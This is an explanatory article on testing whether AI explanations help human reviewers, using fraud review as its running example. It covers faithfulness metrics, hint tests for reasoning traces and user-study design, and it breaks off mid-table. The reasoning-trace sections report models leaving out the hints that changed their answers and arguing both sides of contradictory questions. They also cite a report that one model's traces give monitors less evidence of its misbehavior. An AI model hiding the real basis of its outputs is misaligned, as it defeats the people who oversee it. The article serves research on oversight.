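# Testing whether AI explanations help human oversight: experiments with people compared with automated faithfulness scores

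## What does it mean for an explanation to help oversight?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that builds tools to show why a model produced a given output. Most of these models are too large for anyone to follow directly, so an explanation method gives a person something smaller to look at, such as a short list of the inputs that mattered most. Many such methods exist. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging the field to settle its foundations, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method.

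People often want explanations so that they can oversee AI systems. Someone checks a system's output before it takes effect, and the explanation should make the check better or quicker. Finding out whether it does requires studying the people who do the checking, but researchers have mostly not measured this effect.

### A payment under review

Fraud review at online shops is a good running example because researchers have run experiments on the real job. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works at one large merchant. A model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments scoring under 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Most payments that reach a human analyst score between those two thresholds.

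The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and apparent location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the merchant loses the goods and has to return the money and pay a surcharge, and other fraudsters may hear that the shop is lax. Blocking an honest customer risks losing the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalation usually gets the right answer but takes far more time. Only about 15% of the payments in the study were fraudulent, so an analyst who blocked everything would be wrong about 85% of the time.

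Suppose an order for two phones scores 590, and the model flags it as possible fraud. A list of features with weights appears under the score: the shipping address differs from the billing address (pushes the score up), the card is new to this shop (up), and the account is two years old (down). The analyst can agree with the flag and block the payment, or overrule it and let the order through. The analyst is a reviewer, meaning someone who checks an AI output and decides whether to accept, reject or escalate it. Overreliance is agreeing with a wrong flag, and underreliance is overruling a correct one.

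The law is starting to require that reviewers be able to do this job. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it or stop the system. After a 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The merchant's model is probably exempt, since *Annex III* covers credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud. But software that flags applications for public benefits as possibly fraudulent and leaves the decision to a human case handler is high-risk, according to the European Commission's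 *Essential Services* guidance.

### Kinds of explanation

The weighted list under the score is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. For images, the numbers are shown as a heatmap over the picture. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that "importance" usually means how far the prediction moves relative to some baseline input. The method's designer therefore has to choose both the baseline and the notion of importance.

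An explanation by example shows similar past cases, or training cases that strongly influenced the prediction. The reviewer might see three earlier phone orders, two of which turned out to be fraud. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the phones had been going to the billing address, the score would have been 470 and the payment would have cleared without review.

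Language models and agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) add another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is the written steps that appear alongside an answer or action. The merchant's model is a large collection of decision trees and produces no reasoning trace, but a language model screening the same order could write a paragraph about why the order looked suspicious.

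### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that papers on explanation often conflate. Faithfulness, which other papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Usefulness is a third property, which *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) defines as what an explanation adds to the bare prediction when someone has a decision to make. An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it leads to more accurate verdicts, or equally accurate verdicts in less time, than doing the same task without it.

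Suppose the 590 for the phone order came almost entirely from the buyer's outdated browser, which happened to correlate with fraud in the training data, while the list on the screen gives the mismatched addresses and the new card as the reasons. The list is plausible but unfaithful, and the reviewer has no way of noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, as when a judge reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

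A corrected list that names the browser would be faithful but rather implausible, since a browser version has no obvious connection to theft. That implausibility is useful here, because a reviewer who sees that the score rests on a flimsy reason has grounds to overrule it. Plausibility is therefore a poor target for oversight. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness towards the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right, and most of the payments on this reviewer's screen are legitimate.

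An explanation can also be faithful and plausible without improving a person's decision. Suppose the mismatched addresses did drive the score, but the reviewer had already noticed the mismatch on the screen before reading the list. Reading the explanation then delays the verdict by a few seconds without changing it. Schlegel and colleagues describe a similar case on social media, where a reader may find the explanation of why a post is misleading both plausible and faithful, and share the post anyway.

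An explanation can be useful but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct such a case with a text classifier, and a similar one is easy to construct for payments. A display could be rigged to list sensible-looking features picked at random when the model is right, and obviously irrelevant ones, such as screen resolution and the last digit of the order number, when it is wrong. Reviewers would soon learn to overrule flags that come with irrelevant features, and their accuracy would go up, even though the features listed would have no connection with how the model reached its score.

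Faithfulness and better decisions are therefore not evidence of each other. Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness typically necessary, but allow an exception when the person only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The fraud reviewer comes close to that exception. However, the rigged display would be worthless to an engineer trying to fix the model, and it would stop helping the reviewer if the junk no longer coincided with the errors.

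Asking reviewers whether they like an explanation doesn't show whether it helps oversight. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, warn that most explanations raise user satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. A satisfaction survey that compares a new explanation method with no explanation will therefore almost always favor the method, even if its explanations are poor or wrong.

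### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard way to sort the tests. It divides them into three levels, which differ in who takes part and how real the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a number from the model and the explanation, for instance by deleting the features the explanation ranks highest and recording how far the fraud score falls. Researchers use this number as a proxy metric because it is easier to measure than the outcome they care about, in the hope that it tracks that outcome. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where testing on people would be unethical.

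In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Volunteers with no background in fraud might see a payment and its feature list and predict the model's output, which is called forward simulation. They could also choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for the model to approve the payment. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, and the experimenter controls how hard the task is. The drawback is that fraud analysts aren't employed to predict the model's score.

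Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with practitioners doing their real task. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind, in which working fraud analysts decided on real payments. It argues that an explanation's value to a decision-maker lies mainly in its effect on their accuracy and decision time, and that high fidelity alone is little evidence of benefit in a specific application. Such tests provide the most direct evidence about oversight, but they are slow and expensive, and a result about payment fraud may not carry over to tumours or loan applications.

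Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three levels of evaluation to inform each other, so that the simpler tests would not be used alone. They listed matching proxies to real tasks as an open problem. One of their proposals was a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and measured human performance in every cell. They conceded that filling the table would take a lot of resources, since each cell needs its own experiment in a real application. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues are asking for something similar. They want researchers to treat a property such as stability or sparsity (using few features) as a hypothesis about what helps on a given task, and then to test it.

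### From a high score to a better verdict

For a method with a high faithfulness score to improve fraud review, its explanations must accurately reflect the model, that accuracy must carry through to the reviewer's understanding, and that understanding must improve the reviewer's verdict. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the first two conditions in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They describe a large literature on the first and call the second largely untested. Even when an explanation is accurate, the process can fail at several points on the reviewer's side.

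1. The explanation is faithful. A high score is evidence for this, though different scores can disagree about the same explanation.
2. The reviewer reads it. With a queue of payments waiting, a reviewer may look at the score and the addresses and never reach the list.
3. The reviewer understands it. A weight of +40 beside "new card" means little to someone who does not know what the weights add up to, and a reviewer may take it for evidence that new cards cause fraud.
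4. The reviewer acts on it. Someone can understand perfectly well that the score rests on a browser version and still block the payment, because letting a thief through feels worse than annoying a customer.
5. The verdict improves.

A reviewer can understand an accurate explanation of a model's score and still make the wrong decision. Suppose someone buys phones as a present for their daughter, who lives in another city, and a fraud model flags the payment. The explanation correctly lists the mismatched addresses as a reason for the score. The reviewer reads it, understands it, and blocks an honest order. A real thief's order would have produced the same list. Knowing the reasons behind a score helps the reviewer catch mistakes only if the reasons behind wrong scores tend to look different from the reasons behind right ones, and a faithfulness score doesn't measure whether they do.

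Explanations can also help oversight more than their faithfulness scores suggest. Baer and colleagues raise the possibility that people learn well enough from imperfect explanations until the errors pass some threshold, or that the errors fall in parts of the explanation nobody pays attention to. In either case, raising a faithfulness score by a few points would not help the reviewer.

### How often researchers test with people

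Researchers rarely test explanations with people. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which covers papers from 2023 and 2024, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. A language model classified the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by errors at that rate. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

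Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a more dramatic figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found, they counted 128, or 0.7%, that tested with people. This share is best read as a minimum, because they searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 papers that matched. They would have missed a study that reported its experiment only in the body of the paper. They note that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers that tested with people, the true share would be 7%.

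The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* found that 33% of papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few hand-picked examples, while 58% applied some quantitative evaluation. According to Suh and colleagues, one in five of the papers in that review included an evaluation with users. It therefore seems fair to estimate that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at the main AI conferences do so.

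The share that measured usefulness must be even smaller, because a study can count as "tested with people" without measuring it. Many of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was plainly defective. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. User studies were also rare among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed about a recent project. About 12% had run one, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

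## How are automated faithfulness scores computed, and what do they leave out?

Most automated faithfulness scores assume that changing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest should change the model's output, and that changing the rest should have little effect. The main types of score differ in what they change and what they measure afterwards.

### Deletion and insertion curves

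For a heatmap over a photograph, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the photograph and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Sort the pixels by the importance the heatmap gives them.
3. Replace the most important few percent with a neutral value, such as black, and run the model again.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, and plot the probability against the share removed.

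A deletion score is good when the curve falls steeply early on. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a steep early rise is good.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a benchmark that compares explanation methods on images and text, define the deletion score as the average drop over all the steps. With $L$ removal steps, and $f(x^{(k)})$ for the model's probability after step $k$, it is

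$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog. A program removes the pixels a quarter of the image at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and the probability falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The drops from 0.90 are 0 (before any removal), 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 0.56. If the program starts with the bottom-ranked pixels instead, the probabilities might be 0.88, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10. The gap between the two curves then averages 0.33. This measure, the area between the curves, is high only if the top-ranked pixels matter much more than the bottom-ranked ones.

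### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text usually compute two numbers. Suppose the online shop also runs a classifier on customer messages, and it gives "Please ship both phones to my new address today" a 0.92 probability of fraud. The explanation ranks "new", "address" and "today" highest. Without those words the message reads "Please ship both phones to my", and the probability drops to 0.35. The first number, comprehensiveness, is the size of that drop, 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, which means most of the prediction depended on the three words.

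The program then keeps only "new address today", and the classifier returns 0.88. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Despite the name, a low sufficiency is good, because it means the classifier's output barely fell when the program removed the other words.

In practice the program repeats this at several cut-offs and averages. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the formulas as

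$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\left(p(x) - p(x \setminus x_{q})\right)$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\left(p(x) - p(x_{q})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, $x_q$ is the top $q$ percent of the words, $x \setminus x_q$ is everything else, and $B$ is the set of cut-offs 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If "new address" and "today" would each be enough to trigger the fraud flag, an explanation that lists only "today" gets a good sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score, because the remaining words still trigger the flag when "today" is deleted. The opposite happens with an explanation that lists only "not" for a review that calls a film "not bad". Deleting "not" may flip the verdict, but the classifier can infer very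 little from "not" on its own.

### Remove-and-retrain

Blanking out parts of a photograph can make it unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the input is strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain in 2018 to deal with this problem. The experimenter blanks the pixels that the explanation method ranks highest in every image of the dataset, trains a new model from scratch on the blanked images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on blanked images, their strangeness can no longer account for a drop. If accuracy falls further than it does after blanking random pixels, the explanation method has identified information that the task requires.

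This takes a lot of computation. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that every change in the number of blanked pixels requires training another model. Comparing six explanation methods at five levels of removal would take thirty models.

Remove-and-retrain also evaluates a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier fraud example, the score came almost entirely from an outdated browser, so an explanation that names the browser is faithful. But if we remove the browser from all the training data, the retrained model may learn to use the operating system, which carries much the same information. Accuracy would then hardly change, and the faithful explanation would get a low faithfulness score. The method measures whether the data contain a substitute for the highlighted features, but a reviewer needs to know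 about the model that produced the fraud score.

### Overlap with a known region

Another family of scores compares the heatmap with a region that somebody marked beforehand. In a test called the pointing game, people draw boxes around the objects in a set of photographs, and an explanation scores a hit if the pixel it ranks as most important falls inside the box.

Wang and Wang built a case where the pointing game goes badly wrong. They took a simple linear model that reads handwritten digits, whose weights give an exact explanation of each prediction. They then gave the top-left corner pixel the same large weight for every digit. This raised every digit's score equally, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The exact explanation now pointed to the corner, and its score fell from 100% to zero. The explanation was as faithful as before, but the model now used a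 pixel that no person would have put a box around.

A similar test for text uses words that people marked as important instead of boxes. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of getting a list of important words from a language model: asking for one in the prompt, or computing one from the model's internals. On short biographies of medical workers, the best prompted list from one Llama model scored 59 out of 100 for overlap with the human choices, against 39 for the best computed list. But when the researchers masked the listed words and counted how often the prediction changed, the computed lists were generally more faithful. Overlap with human choices measures plausibility, and it can be higher for the less faithful method.

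Researchers can fix the overlap test by training a model so that they know which features it uses. Li and colleagues painted patches onto some images and reversed those images' labels, so a model trained on the set could predict correctly only by using the patches. A faithful heatmap for such a model must highlight the patch. However, the test covers only a specially trained model with one conspicuous cue, and a method that passes may still struggle with a model that combines many weak cues.

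### Strange inputs and arbitrary replacements

Remove-and-retrain takes too much computation for routine use, so most researchers stay with deletion scores and accept the strange inputs. Wang and Wang measured how much this distorts the results by comparing several heatmap methods with a random ranking of pixels on a standard set of photographs. At first, masking random pixels lowered the classifier's score faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, one of the best-known heatmap methods. A faster drop is usually taken to mean a better explanation, so the random ranking appeared to be better than Grad-CAM.

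Part of the cause is the shape of the masked areas. Grad-CAM highlights a solid blob, while random masking scatters isolated dots across the whole image, and the dots disrupt the classifier more. Heatmap methods that highlight scattered pixels also get better deletion scores than methods that highlight blobs. Wang and Wang then confined the random dots to the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and this lowered the classifier's score faster than either approach alone. So the deletion score depends partly on how the masked pixels are arranged, which has nothing to do with faithfulness, as well as on where they are.

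The program must also replace what it removes. For images, the replacement may be black, average grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the image, and Wang and Wang report that there is no theoretical basis for treating any of these as free of information. Suppose an explanation of a payment's high fraud score names the age of the card, and the program "removes" this feature by setting it to zero. Zero means a brand-new card, which is what made the payment suspicious, so the score stays high and a correct explanation fails the test. If the program used the average card age for all customers instead, the score would fall and the same explanation would pass.

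A deletion score can also be low for a correct explanation that measures something other than the effect of deleting a feature. Consider a toy model that outputs $2a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. An explanation that reports how sensitive the output is to each feature ranks $a$ first, with 2 against 1. An explanation that reports how much each feature contributed to the output ranks $b$ first, with 10 against 2. Both are correct, but the second gets the higher deletion score because deleting $b$ lowers the output more.

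### When the metrics disagree

These errors are large enough that different metrics often pick different explanations as the best. Chan and colleagues ranked four explanations of a classifier's verdict on the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They used sufficiency and a decision-flip metric, which measures the share of top-ranked words that must be removed before the verdict changes. Each metric's top explanation came last on the other.

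Li and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with nine image classifiers and five language models. Their results for one image classifier, ResNet-50, show the pattern:

| Explanation | Deletion (higher is better) | Area between curves (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Planted patch (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
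| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's weights predict the changes in the output when the input is randomly changed many times. Each of the three real methods ranks first on at least one metric. Grad-CAM barely beats random pixels on deletion, which fits what Wang and Wang found, but it leads on the area between the curves. Random pixels score close to zero on that metric because removing pixels from either end of a random ranking has about the same effect on the output, so the two curves nearly match.

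Across all the image models and methods tested, the correlation between deletion and the area between the curves was only 0.29, although both come from the same masking procedure. The area between the curves did, however, agree moderately with infidelity and with a consensus score, which compares a model's explanation with the average explanation for a group of models. The strongest correlation between any two metrics had a magnitude of about 0.6. No explanation method was reliably best, even within one family of models. Integrated Gradients, for example, did well on two of the larger ResNets but poorly on ResNet-50.

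This lets researchers make choices that favor their own methods. Wang and Wang observe that researchers often introduce a new metric alongside their own new explanation method to show off the method's advantages.

Chan and colleagues proposed a way to test the metrics themselves, which they call diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Writing $u \succ v$ for "$u$ is more faithful than $v$", and $u \succ_F v$ for "metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful than $v$", it is

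$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

The definition seems to require pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known, and nobody has such pairs. Chan and colleagues instead paired an explanation from a real method with one made of random numbers. The real one is very likely more faithful, and they prove that if this assumption fails with probability at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers.

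Comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity, at 77% on one classifier and 76% on the other. Sufficiency reached 74% and 75%. A metric based only on whether deleting the top word flips the verdict scored 8% and 10%, because deleting one word rarely flips the verdict and both explanations then tie at zero. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also needed only five runs of the model per explanation, while two metrics that delete or add words one at a time needed 87 on average.

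Even the best of these metrics fails to rank a real explanation above random numbers about one time in four. Developers usually have to make a harder comparison, between two methods that both look sensible. The test may also overstate how well the metrics perform, because two of the real methods in it rely on altering the input and observing the output, as the metrics do.

Averaging comprehensiveness over thousands of inputs removes much of this noise, so a developer can use the average to discard a worthless method. But a reviewer checking one payment has only one explanation, and its score is weak evidence about whether to believe it.

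### Hint tests for reasoning traces

A reasoning trace doesn't assign weights that can be ranked, so researchers introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. The usual test has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong option, for instance a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
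3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to C.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of these cases in which it does.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test widely known. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in that work, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 newer or open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

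How often traces acknowledged the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% for a hint supposedly from a leaked answer key, 54% for the professor's opinion, and 36% when the prompt told the model that it had chosen the option itself in an earlier conversation. The lower rates are more worrying because social pressure is common in ordinary use.

Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the trace with the final answer. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A reviewer who sees only the answer would get a much less faithful account than the headline rate suggests.

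DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, so the rise from 25% and 39% to about 70% can't be read as progress. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment.

The standard used to judge faithfulness can, by itself, greatly change the share of traces counted as faithful. Young (2026) ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 traces in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A list of text patterns counted 74.4% as faithful, the same patterns backed by a panel of three language models counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as sole judge counted 69.7%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel's method and seventh under Claude. For the professor hint, the panel's method counted 97% of traces as faithful and Claude counted 54%.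 They disagreed on 885 of these traces, and Claude was stricter on 883 of them. Most of those traces mention the professor, but the classifiers differed on whether the model relied on the professor's opinion or only mentioned it. Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against and does not claim that any of them is correct.

The hint test also leaves out cases where a hint influences a model without changing its answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this influence directly in three families of open models. On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the hinted option by a roughly constant amount. A shift of 2, for example, raises an option from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%. The hint test therefore mostly counts cases where the model was already uncertain. The shift persisted when the prompt attributed the hint to a dog, and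 when it warned the model not to trust the source.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it compresses a vast computation into a few sentences and can still report other real steps. They took traces that had failed the hint test, replaced each with an ellipsis, and checked whether the model's answer changed. In many settings it changed for more than a fifth of the traces, which shows that those traces influenced the answer. They also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention it came close to 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. With hints in the form of metadata or marked answer options, generating more traces barely raised the chance of a mention.

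This argument is a good reason not to call every trace that omits the deciding factor a fabrication. It helps less with oversight, because a reviewer gets only one trace and can't catch the error if that factor is missing, whatever researchers call the omission.

Models also produce unfaithful traces without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for some production models but was far lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates cannot be compared with the hint results, which count only cases where a hint changed the answer.

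OpenAI has moved towards a more practical question, whether someone reading the trace could detect misbehavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, call this property monitorability and measure it with three kinds of test, one of which changes the prompt much as the hint test does. In these tests a language model stands in for the human reader, and this substitute needs its own validation. The team released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), with a filter to remove cases where chance variation hides the effect of the change. The newest results are discouraging. According to OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

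### What the scores are good for

Automated scores are cheap and repeatable. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude judge all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each, which is less than a minute of a fraud analyst's time costs. With the same model, data and settings, another laboratory can run the same program and expect nearly the same score. A developer can also rerun the program after every change to the software.

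Automated faithfulness scores are most convincing when they are used to rule out an explanation method. In the ResNet-50 results, random pixels scored far worse than every real method on three of the four metrics. A related check scrambles the model's internal parameters and computes the heatmaps again. If a method's heatmaps hardly change, they can't have depended much on what the model had learned, and the method fails. Some methods that fail this check produce attractive heatmaps because they trace the outlines of objects, so a person judging by eye might have approved them.

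### No reader, no task, no cost of reading

Comprehensiveness is calculated from the model's probabilities and a ranking of words, so it doesn't depend on how, or whether, anyone reads the explanation. The explanation of the flagged message scores 0.57 whether the three words appear in red on the reviewer's screen, in a table of decimals, or in an unopened log file. Automated scores can also be poor guides to people's opinions of an explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, found only weak correlations between seven automated scores and the ratings of 167 people, and even ratings don't directly measure how well people perform with an explanation.

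The formula also has no term for the correct verdict. The program uses the class the model predicted, so explanations of a false alarm and a real fraud can both score 0.57.

These scores also don't measure how long a trace takes to read. In Young's tests, the median trace from the small open model OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). That is roughly 2,900 English words, or more than ten minutes of reading for a single multiple-choice question. The median trace from GPT-OSS-120B was a quarter as long. In the hint test, a trace can get full credit for acknowledging the hint once, even at the very end.

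## How does an experiment measure a reviewer's accuracy and response time?

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers give people cases with known answers. They show the explanation to some participants and withhold it from others, then record each person's verdicts and response times. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answers. Response time is the time from when a case appears to when the participant decides. The implications for oversight depend on the participants' task and on what the researchers compared the results with.

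### Four tasks

In forward simulation, a participant predicts whether the model will flag an order, such as the earlier one for two phones. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the order, the flag and the explanation, and predicts what the model would do if the order were changed, for example if it were going to the billing address. Both tasks test predictions about the model, so a participant can do well without knowing anything about fraud.

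Researchers can also ask participants about the payment itself, either whether the flag is right or whether to approve or block the payment with the flag on the screen as advice. Participants have to think about the flag to judge it, but they can ignore it when deciding on the payment. Deciding with advice is the closest of these tasks to a reviewer's job.

An experiment can show the advice with the case or after the participant has given a first answer. Of the reliance studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed, 20 collected a first answer and 4 showed the advice at once. A first answer lets the researcher see exactly when the advice changed someone's mind. But committing to an answer may make people more critical of the advice, and it differs from work such as fraud review, where the analyst normally sees the score from the start.

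Simulation is harder to test properly than it looks. In the version of forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, a participant would see an input together with an explanation and predict the model's output for that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations then give the answer away. LIME, a popular feature-attribution method, comes with an estimate of the model's predicted probability. Their own forward test therefore uses separate cases for learning and for testing:

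1. Participants study 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They go back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output on altered inputs, first without explanations of the original predictions and then with them. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so participants could not score well by working out the true answer and assuming that the model had found it too.

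Thirty-two undergraduates completed 39 of these tests, which covered five explanation methods and two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted people's income brackets. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and a model that explains its predictions by showing a similar training example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points, each give or take 9. None of the other 18 comparisons showed an effect clearly different from zero. Even if no method helped, about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual statistical threshold by luck, so this is weak evidence for either method. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out that the other methods helped.

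No participant in this study did both rounds without explanations, so some of the gain in the forward test could come from seeing the same 16 examples a second time. Researchers still use simulation widely, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to explanations of language models.

### Four arms

An arm is a group of participants, or a set of cases, assigned to one version of the screen. To show that an explanation's content caused a gain, researchers need four arms: no AI, the AI's output alone, the output with the explanation, and the output with a placebo explanation.

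In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a decision experiment with three of these arms. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. Some of them got advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The 18 people who worked without AI got 46% right, the 19 who saw only the AI's recommendation got 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations got 74%.

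Comparing explanations only with unaided work would have attributed a 28-point gain to them, but the recommendation alone accounts for 22 of those points. The remaining six points are less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treats the 2,016 answers in the two advised arms as independent. Those answers came from only 84 people, and someone who trusts the AI about one meal will probably trust it about the next. A person who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

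A placebo arm would show whether the content of the explanations mattered, but few researchers include one. The placebo might be a list of random features in the same format, or a sentence that gives no real reason. If the placebo helps as much as the real explanation, the benefit came from having something extra on the screen, which may make people slow down or trust the advice more. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study of a system recommending healthy choices, in which placebo explanations changed users' trust as much as real ones did.

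*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared real, placebo and no explanations, but it used language models as the judges. Their accuracy was 45.0% without explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 47.9% with real explanations, and the differences were well within what chance could produce. Without the placebo condition, the rise from 45.0% to 47.9% might have made the real explanations look mildly promising.

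The same comparisons work for the other tasks, with some changes. In simulation, participants predict the model's output, so the output-alone arm shows them past cases with the model's outputs but no explanations. The no-AI arm measures how well they can predict the model by guessing the true answer. When the task is to judge whether an output is right, people in the no-AI arm answer the underlying question themselves, which shows how many of the model's errors they could have spotted from their own knowledge. It also helps to set the expected score for random guessing in advance, as *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) did by making each of two possible answers correct on half of the trials.

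### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group works without explanations and the other with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
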